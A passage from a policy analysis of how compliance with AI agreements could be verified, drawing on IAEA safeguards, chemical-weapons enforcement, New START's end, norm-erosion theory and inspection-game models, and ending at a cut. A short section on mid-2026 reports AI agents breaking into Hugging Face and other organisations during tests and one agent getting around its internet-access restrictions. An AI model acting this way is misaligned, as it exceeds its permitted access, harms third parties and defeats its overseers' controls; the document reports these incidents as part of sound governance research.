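False alarms would make it expensive to shut down sites during an inquiry. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a site with 100,000 of them would lose $4.8 million a day in rental value, or $48 million over a ten-day inquiry. Ten such shutdowns of innocent sites a month would cost almost $6 billion a year, and customers would lose services they relied on. Inspectors could limit the damage by shutting down sites only after a second test, or by disconnecting the fast links between groups of chips so that most inference could continue.

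The host would still control the switch. It could refuse to turn off a military site, or it could claim that a hospital depended on the servers. Giving the inspectorate a remote switch would avoid this problem, but anyone who gained control of it could shut down a country's AI services. China has already objected to possible backdoors in Nvidia's chips, and the United States would also object to a switch that China could influence. A power-down also can't stop work at a hidden site until inspectors find it.

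### The veto

Each of these responses requires someone with the authority to order it. The Security Council would be a poor choice for AI because the United States and China are both permanent members, and either could veto measures against itself. In the Iranian case, by comparison, Russia and China can use their vetoes to protect a partner.

One alternative is a council in which the accused state cannot vote. Another is to have penalties take effect unless members vote to stop them. The Security Council used this method in its 2015 resolution on Iran. Any country that was still part of the nuclear agreement could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief. Because a veto could only block continued relief, no permanent member could use one to prevent the sanctions from returning.

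A voting rule can stop a great power from blocking a decision, but other countries still have to carry it out. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China could not prevent this, but they called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. Iran still has not reopened its damaged nuclear sites to inspectors.

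An agreement between only the United States and China may have no council that could outvote either side. The injured party's most credible response would be to resume the AI work it had agreed to limit. Because it could do this without anyone's permission, the threat might deter a violation, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

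## How verification norms form and become stricter

The IAEA's present powers took almost forty years to develop. Under its first safeguards rules, from 1961, an inspector could enter a country only with the government's consent, after at least a week's notice, and by a route the government had chosen. By 1997 the agency had a model agreement that let it take samples at places a state had never declared. Only part of the nuclear record fits the common explanation that violations make norms stricter by alarming other governments into giving inspectors new rights. Some important steps followed no violation, and the explanation fails badly for biological weapons.

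### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A state can break a norm and still recognise it, and if the state feels it has to justify itself, that is evidence that the norm exists. For example, the United States explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which was a sign of a norm against mines.

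"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes the life cycle of a successful norm as promotion, spread and internalisation. First, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to accept the norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and promoted the treaty that protects medical staff in war. Once enough governments have accepted a norm, it spreads faster, because the others want to belong, to be well thought of and to look legitimate to their own citizens. Finally, states internalise the norm, and hardly anyone still debates it.

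A norm rarely starts to spread faster until about a third of states have accepted it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty countries, in 1930, but another 48 adopted it over the next twenty years. Which states accept the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if its absence would undermine the norm's purpose, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. For AI clusters, the United States and China are plainly critical, and the signatures of sixty countries without large clusters would achieve little.

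The theory is better at describing how norms develop than at predicting it. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why the tipping point occurs or how to predict where it will come, and many norms never reach it.

### How to measure a commitment

A norm can spread without becoming law. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, grade international commitments on three scales:

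- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must or must not do.
- Delegation is how much authority they give a third party to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties to negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, but this obligation is very imprecise. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and human rights, was fairly precise but explicitly not binding. American-Soviet arms treaties were binding and precise, but the two governments judged each other's compliance, so delegation was low.

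Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition of legalisation so that researchers can test whether legalisation improves it. Their scales also measure little about access. Inspectors who may go anywhere but can only report what they see have less delegated authority than a court that never visits a site.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The United States, Britain and Canada declared in 1945 that they would not share nuclear technology for peaceful uses without effective safeguards. David Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that buyers, especially newly independent countries, found the idea of foreign inspectors close to outrageous. He writes that when the United States arranged for Thailand to propose that countries could volunteer their own plants for inspection, most delegates thought it naive. The IAEA now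 relies on the resulting clause for its inspections in most of the world.

The first nuclear safeguards agreements, from 1959, covered individual items, such as one reactor or one shipment of fuel. They were meant to stop buyers from misusing what a supplier had sold them (Mayhew, 2023). The 1961 rules applied only to research reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, but the Soviet Union and India still opposed them.

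In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position and strongly supported safeguards, although no state had been caught diverting material. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the year before, and the IAEA also mentions Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. By 1968 the agency's rules covered almost every type of nuclear plant. Only India, Israel and Pakistan still have item-by-item agreements.

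The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, required much broader safeguards. Its model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, covers all nuclear material in a country, including material it produces itself. The superpowers wanted the treaty, but the industrial states that would be inspected bargained hard over how intrusive inspections would be. They thought the older rules left too much to the discretion of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agreement therefore confined routine inspections to agreed points inside each plant, cut the maximum number of visits and listed the tasks inspectors could perform.

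Inspections came to cover whole countries, but inspectors lost some of their freedom inside the buildings. The rules also became more precise, and much of the added precision protected the inspected state. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect the same bargain, in which operators may accept coverage of every large cluster if the agreement specifies exactly what inspectors may examine.

Acceptance was slow at first. The IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) took six years to negotiate their agreement and bring it into force. By the early 1980s almost all industrialised countries had joined the treaty, and 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force at the end of 2024.

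### India's test and the suppliers' response

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. India had promised both countries to use their help for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no IAEA agreement covered the reactor, so the IAEA had no violation to report.

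The exporters reacted instead. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. Their guidelines, published in 1978, list equipment and material that members should export only if the buyer accepts safeguards on them. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members.

The guidelines brought more plants under inspection but gave inspectors no new rights inside them. On the legalisation scales, they are precise but not legally binding, and each government decides on its own exports. They are the closest nuclear precedent for the American rules that allow chip exports to foreign data centres in exchange for site checks.

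The suppliers did not make comprehensive safeguards a general condition of new exports until 1992, by which time a more alarming case had arisen.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards, but after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme there. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that Iraq had carried out some of the work at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was visiting. The main problem was the safeguards agreement, which in practice limited inspectors to points in declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

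Fischer adds that the agency had become preoccupied with small discrepancies in the accounts of declared plants, which he called "mufomania", after MUF, the abbreviation for "material unaccounted for". Experts spent years arguing about whether the IAEA could safeguard a large reprocessing plant in Germany or Japan while Iraq and North Korea worked in secret.

The IAEA made some changes quickly, such as its 1992 rule on early notice of new plants, for which its board considered existing agreements sufficient. Wider access for inspectors took longer because it needed a new agreement. After several years of legal study and field trials, a committee of member states negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997, and the board approved it that May. The agreement gave inspectors access to whole nuclear sites and, when they had questions, to places beyond them.

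Rosenthal and colleagues identify several conditions for success besides alarm about Iraq. The United States pushed for the new measures from the highest level of government, and IAEA staff did the technical work. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed to accept at least some of the measures themselves, though China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. North Korea's case added to the pressure. Iraq could not influence the talks because it had lost a war.

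Governments also weakened the proposal so that they could agree on it. The IAEA had suggested that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The final text requires routine reports of exports only, with no systematic verification, and its lists omit goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

#### Did inspectors gain a new right or use an old one?

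Lawyers still disagree about how much authority the IAEA had before 1997. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014) rejects the view that the 1972 model agreement already let the agency look for undeclared material. It calls this view revisionist and attributes it to American pressure after the Gulf War, saying that officials and states had read the agreement more narrowly for twenty years. It also notes with approval that many states remain unpersuaded.

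Fischer, who was at the agency in the 1960s, disagrees. He says the drafters knew that unexplained losses might point to a secret plant and expected special inspections to follow if intelligence services found one. But he accepts that in practice inspectors kept to declared plants. His account seems more convincing on what the text allowed, but the critic has a point about what governments come to expect. If inspectors leave a power unused for two decades, governments will treat its sudden use as a new demand. An AI inspectorate should therefore use its wider rights of access from the start, including at sites nobody suspects.

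### How far the Additional Protocol spread

Australia's protocol came into force in December 1997. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted one. At the end of 2022, 134 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The number rose to 136 by the end of 2023, 137 by the end of 2024 and 138 by mid-2025.

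According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the 137 states with an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024 were 73% of the world's 188 states without nuclear weapons. The protocol passed Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third of states, here about 63, before March 2009. Adoption then slowed instead of accelerating, from an average of about seven states a year before that date to just over three a year afterwards. Half of the states without a protocol in force in 2009 still had none at the end of 2024.

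The count is a crude measure, because a country with no nuclear industry has little reason to adopt the Additional Protocol quickly. States that have several facilities but no protocol in force matter more. In 2009 Rosenthal and colleagues listed six in the treaty: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since brought a protocol into force. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Almost every state accepts comprehensive safeguards with little debate, which makes them close to an internalised norm. The Additional Protocol has spread widely but has not reached that point.

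Suppliers might have closed the gap by refusing to sell to states without a protocol. They discussed this in October 1997, and Fischer correctly expected them to be reluctant to change their requirements. They have since adopted such a condition, which allows for regional arrangements, for enrichment and reprocessing technology but not for nuclear trade in general.

The nuclear system took six years to get from the discovery in Iraq to an approved text, which would be too long for an AI agreement. At the 6 to 24 months per cycle of AI capabilities mentioned earlier, 3 to 12 cycles would pass before the first country could sign.

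### The Biological Weapons Convention

Large violations do not reliably lead to stronger verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

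This programme was far larger than Iraq's, and the confession came at almost the same time. Governments responded by studying possible verification measures and, from 1995, negotiating a protocol with declarations and site visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed. The convention has almost 190 parties but no inspectors. It has a small support office and a system of annual reports that many members do not file.

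The ban itself survived. The Soviet Union hid and denied its programme rather than defend it, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test means it recognised the norm. A scandal can leave a norm against a weapon intact without creating a norm in favour of inspection.

Several differences from Iraq could explain the outcome, though two cases are too few to show which mattered most. The United States led the campaign for the Additional Protocol but stopped the protocol on biological weapons. Russia was a great power that could limit visits to its military laboratories, while Iraq had been defeated. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a small stock of bacteria can grow into a large one within days and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment. And the IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and a board when Iraq's programme came to light, whereas the biological convention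 had no inspection system to strengthen.

The last difference does fit a wider pattern. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly when they want to. This seems right, because if the United States or China committed a major AI violation, it would still be powerful and have a say in the reform, as the Soviet Union did. Verification may be easier for AI chips in one respect, because they cannot reproduce as pathogens can.

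### Where the AI commitments stand

Four commitments give outsiders some role in checking AI developers, or at least raise the possibility. All four apply to companies, and none lets one country inspect clusters in another.

| Commitment | Who is bound | Obligation | Precision | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Voluntary | Clear about what to publish, vague about limits | Mainly the company |
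| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Depends on the terms of access | Outside evaluators inside the company |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Voluntary | Lists types of control rather than technical limits | The company, a board committee and an external auditor |
| Illinois audit law | Developers covered by the law | Legally binding | Depends on the audit standard | Outside auditors |

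In the Seoul commitments, which came out of an international AI summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds. Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could say that none do and still keep its promise.

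Embedding evaluators inside AI companies would be a bigger change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see training as it happens instead of testing a finished model. Their authority would depend on details such as who pays them, whether they can see training logs, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes, and they would have very little if the company could dismiss them.

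Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Associated Press reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Appointing an official does not make the accord any more binding, but an external auditor could make it more credible, particularly if the audited company did not choose the auditor alone.

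Illinois ranks highest on obligation because its requirement is law, so a developer cannot drop it by changing its own policy. The standard the auditor applies is just as important, because a company audited only against its own safety plan can make the audit easier by writing a weaker plan. Nuclear operators cannot do this, because the IAEA and the state negotiate how safeguards will apply at each plant.

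In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, outside checking of AI is still in the promotion stage. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic looks like the imitation that helps a norm spread, but two companies in one country are a small sample, and companies have abandoned voluntary pledges before. A few Chinese developers, including Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, but both promises of September 2026 came from American companies, so they do not yet give China any evidence it could check for itself.

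## How norms erode or survive after violations

One violation does not end a norm, because other states can still expect each other to follow it. The damage depends largely on what the violator says and how other states respond. A government that denies the violation, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, or claims a special excuse still accepts the rule. A government that rejects the rule invites others to reject it too. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) suggest that an American breach of the ban on torture might strengthen the ban if Washington defended its conduct as an exception or other states condemned it. They add that constant violation would eventually destroy any norm, because states would stop trusting each other to keep it.

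### Two theories of erosion

Panke and Petersohn (2012) trace norm erosion to unpunished violations. The norm is gone once states stop describing the prohibited practice as a violation.

One example is the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare. A 1936 protocol required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany, Britain and the United States sank ships without warning in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but did not base his sentence on that violation because the Allies had done much the same.

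*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six cases to illustrate when a challenge to a norm succeeds. The challengers have to be stronger than the states that defend the norm. If they are, a vague norm in a stable environment usually survives with a narrower meaning, while a precise norm, which can't be reinterpreted, dies if the wider environment changes. This is awkward for arms control because inspectors can only check precise limits.

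Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute over a norm. In a dispute over application, states accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires. Under an AI agreement, for example, they might disagree about whether two linked data centres count as one cluster. A dispute over validity is about whether anyone should have to follow the norm, as it would be if a state claimed that no foreigner should ever count a country's chips.

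Disputes over how to apply a norm can make it clearer. In 2008 France's foreign minister wanted to apply the "responsibility to protect", a norm against mass atrocities, to Myanmar, whose rulers had refused foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments disagreed, which settled that the norm does not usually cover natural disasters. By contrast, the ban on commercial whaling weakened as the argument moved from how to apply it to whether it was justified. The 1982 moratorium had stopped nearly all commercial whaling by the end of the decade, but Norway resumed it in 1993, and Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 to do the same.

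*International Norm Disputes*, a later book by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), supports this distinction, provided that disputes over application do not become permanent. In its recent cases, disputes turned to validity when states thought international institutions treated them unfairly, while the challengers' power mattered more in its historical cases. Iran's complaints that the IAEA is biased are therefore a worse sign for safeguards than its arguments about particular sites.

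Scholars disagree about whether norms die, partly because they measure norm strength differently. *Why norms rarely die* argues that the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare are still alive, because compliance rises and falls and interpretations shift. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that some scholars look at a norm's legal status, others at compliance or at how far states agree on it, and that they often reach conflicting conclusions. A treaty can do well on one measure and badly on another, as the next three cases show.

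### Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up the stockpile it declared but kept some weapons, and its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW to name those responsible. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia then vetoed its renewal, and it ended in November 2017.

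The convention's other members moved the task to a body without a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators. Until then, its inspectors had said only whether chemical weapons had been used. In 2020 its new investigation team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. France, on behalf of 46 countries, then proposed suspending Syria's voting rights. The motion passed in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. It was the OPCW's first such penalty, as the Associated Press noted in Newsday (2026).

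L'Orient Today (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, and it did not end the attacks. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, Syria's new envoy to the OPCW says the old government used chemical weapons for 12 years, most recently on 5 December 2024, three days before President Bashar al-Assad fell. The envoy has an interest in blaming the old government, but OPCW investigators had already confirmed many of the earlier attacks.

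The new government has cooperated. In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council approved faster destruction of any remaining weapons on site. The 2021 motion had suspended Syria's rights until members decided that it had declared everything, according to Oman Observer. In November 2025 the members relaxed this condition and let the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision (DW). Relaxing the condition seems sensible for a government that inherited the violation, although it meant that Syria regained its vote while it still had hidden munitions to destroy.

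Assad's government always denied using chemical weapons, and Russia disputed the evidence. Neither claimed a right to use them, so the ban itself was never in dispute. Russia came closer to challenging the validity of the rules when it rejected the OPCW's authority to name perpetrators, but that dispute was about verification. The violations made verification stricter, because Russia's veto pushed a large majority of member states to give inspectors that authority, which they had previously lacked.

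Ukraine is a harder test because the accused is a great power. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and in 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use of chemicals had become widespread. In samples from the front, OPCW laboratories have found CS, a tear gas that the convention allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. The experts who reported this had no mandate to say who was responsible. Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine in turn.

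Other states have responded mildly. In November 2023 they declined to re-elect Russia to the OPCW's council, and Britain later sanctioned the Russian troops it blames for using chemical weapons. On Panke and Petersohn's account, the danger is that frequent, low-level use continues with little penalty until armies treat it as normal. Russia's denials suggest that this has not happened yet.

### North Korea's withdrawal

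North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992. Within months, IAEA samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium plants.

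That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of that period in 1993. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017.

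North Korea first disputed the inspectors' findings and later refused to be bound by the rule. In 2022 it passed a law that, according to its leader, Kim Jong Un, made its nuclear status irreversible. The Security Council answered each of its six nuclear tests with a unanimous resolution, so China and Russia repeatedly voted to punish a neighbour. The penalties did not make North Korea disarm, but they kept other states from treating its weapons as lawful.

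That unity has since weakened. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. Eleven governments then set up their own monitoring team. As in the Syrian case, states that wanted the checks to continue moved them to a body not subject to the veto, although the new team lacks the Council's authority.

No other state has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the almost 24 years since North Korea announced its withdrawal. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the sanctions on North Korea deterred anyone, since most members never wanted nuclear weapons and some that could build them, such as Japan and South Korea, have American protection. The parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 members still includes North Korea.

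### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail to agree on a final document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four drafts. Long passages on Iran's non-compliance and the attacks on its nuclear sites shrank to one bracketed paragraph, which included a line that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and all mention of North Korea disappeared. The dispute over Iran still blocked agreement.

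*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes Viet as calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But it also reports that governments expressed general support for the treaty throughout, and the treaty's obligations continue without a final document. Consensus is also a demanding test, because one country can block it.

The arguments were mostly about how to apply the NPT. The United States accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Iran accused the nuclear powers of breaking their promise to disarm. Both appealed to the treaty rather than rejecting it. The warning by Zimmermann and colleagues about permanent disputes is still relevant, though, because the next conference is not due until 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds strong rhetorical support but weak follow-through, which is probably the fairest summary.

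### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020, when the two sides agreed to a pandemic halt, and never resumed before the treaty ended almost six years later. On 9 August 2022 Russia formally suspended American inspections, saying that the United States was obstructing Russian ones. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, this time citing a grievance outside it, American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped carrying out its verification provisions, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In response, the United States withheld much of its own treaty data.

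New START's limits mostly held without inspections, although this is now hard to confirm. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a modernised one instead.

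Nothing replaced it on that date. CFR, an American think tank, mentions reports that the two governments agreed to keep talking about a successor. In May the nuclear review conference dropped a reference to a successor from its draft. The two countries now have no binding limits on their strategic weapons and no right to inspect each other's bases.

Panke and Petersohn's conditions fit these cases fairly well:

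| Norm | Main challengers | Are they stronger than the defenders? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chemical weapons | Syria, later allegedly Russia | No | Ban survives, with more powerful investigators |
| No new nuclear-armed states | North Korea | No | No other state has left the treaty |
| American and Russian inspections of strategic weapons | Russia, then both parties | Yes, as there were only two parties | Inspections and limits have ended |

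New START was also precise, and its environment changed with the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal. The theory predicts that norms die under these conditions. But it is easy to judge who was stronger once the outcome is known, and New START had an expiry date from the beginning. Three cases cannot separate the challengers' power from other explanations.

The New START case is the most worrying for AI because an agreement between the United States and China alone would likewise have no other members to condemn a violation. If either government lost interest, the norm could end without anyone openly rejecting it. Adding more countries would mean that someone could still object, although the members would not have equal power.

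### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The pledge implied that Anthropic would pause if those measures were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026.

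One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards, such as protecting models against the most capable state hackers. Its main argument was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

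Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits it to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay them if all its close competitors can make such a case and it has not matched their safeguards. If it is in a close race with a careless competitor, it promises only to consider a pause. Anthropic itself judges which of these situations it is in.

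Some critics think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now regard all AI companies' safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger an expensive pause. They still fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was binding, and for new reports that rely mainly on the company's own account.

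Unlike a violator that denies or excuses what it did, Anthropic rewrote its rule before the rule required a pause, and said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It disputed that a company should have to stop alone, but still recommended strict safeguards for the whole industry. The American case against New START was partly similar, since it objected that the treaty left China free to build up its nuclear arsenal. A collective rule might satisfy both objections, but neither Anthropic nor Washington had one to replace what it gave up.

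Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. That would start erosion in Panke and Petersohn's sense, because nobody can penalise a company for editing a voluntary policy.

#### After the incidents of mid-2026

The companies' conduct later in the year was more mixed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned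 for October.

Anthropic paused some work five months after dropping its pledge, and companies responded to the most visible failures with restraint rather than by claiming that such failures were acceptable. This is consistent with an emerging norm of stopping after an accident, but a company also has ordinary commercial reasons to stop when its software breaks into other people's computers. The original pledge was to pause before any harm had occurred, which is harder. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and no inspectorate could confirm that the chips were idle.

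The record is too short to say whether the norm is eroding. Since North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, about 190 other states have had almost 24 years to follow it, or roughly 4,500 state-years. The 11 other companies with safety frameworks have had about ten months to respond to Anthropic's change, or roughly nine company-years. Both totals overstate the evidence, since many of those states and companies had no reason to leave the treaty or weaken their frameworks. Stronger evidence would come from a company delaying a valuable model while a close rival went ahead, if outside evaluators could confirm the delay.

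## Whether verification makes states and companies comply

A state that passes every inspection might have kept the agreement without inspectors, and a company that pauses training after an accident might have paused without any norm. Researchers cannot observe what a party would have done without verification, so they estimate the effect of verification using models, statistics and a few experiments.

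### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that might gain from breaking a rule. Game theorists first applied these models to arms control in the 1960s, and later to auditing and pollution (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection plan that leads the other party to obey the rule, even if that party would choose strategically when and how to break it.

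In the simplest version, a party that complies gains nothing. A violation gains G if it goes undetected and costs S if inspectors detect it. With a detection probability of p,

expected gain from a violation = (1 − p) × G − p × S

Suppose a state or company gains G from a violation that goes undetected and loses S if it is caught. If it compares only these amounts, it complies when the chance of detection, p, exceeds G ÷ (G + S). If G is 10 and S is 90, a chance just over 10% is enough. If S is only 5, the chance must be about 67%.

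This formula holds only if a violator loses its gain when it is caught. A state that diverts uranium may have to give it back, but a state that has finished training a model can keep a copy of the weights. If the violator always keeps its gain, p has to exceed G ÷ S, which is impossible when the gain is larger than the penalty.

| Gain (G) | Penalty (S) | Detection needed if the violator loses its gain | Detection needed if it keeps its gain |
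|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% | No probability is enough |
| 1,000 | 90 | 92% | No probability is enough |

A government might value a forbidden AI model very highly if it expected a lasting military lead. The penalty is also uncertain, because other governments have to agree to impose it. If a violator sees only a 20% chance that they will, a penalty of 90 has an expected value of 18, and the detection probability needed to deter a gain of 10 rises from 10% to 36%. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, as in the earlier example, the expected penalty once caught has to be more than 2.3 times the gain, or 3.3 times if the violator keeps the model.

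Inspectors also respond to incentives. If everyone seems to comply, inspections look like a waste of money and governments may cut them, which makes cheating attractive again. In the model, when both sides choose freely, the violation rate settles at the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a violator. If an inspection costs $1 million and catching a violator is worth $100 million, the rate is 1%. A harsher penalty then reduces inspections without reducing violations. An inspectorate can avoid this result by committing in advance to a high enough inspection rate, which is one reason to protect its budget from yearly bargaining.

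Quotas create a different problem, because the host can see when inspectors have used theirs up. Suppose inspectors may visit a site once in two months, a visit always detects a violation in progress, G is 10 and S is 90. If inspectors come in the first month, the operator can cheat safely in the second. If they always wait for the second month, it can cheat safely in the first. Their best plan is to come in the first month with a probability of 1 in 11 and otherwise in the second, but the operator can still expect to gain about 0.9 by cheating. If inspectors instead tossed a coin each month to decide whether to visit, they would still average one visit, but the operator could expect to lose 40 by cheating in either month. An AI agreement with an annual quota, like New START's 18 inspections, should therefore allow some random visits outside the quota.

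### Why most states keep most treaties

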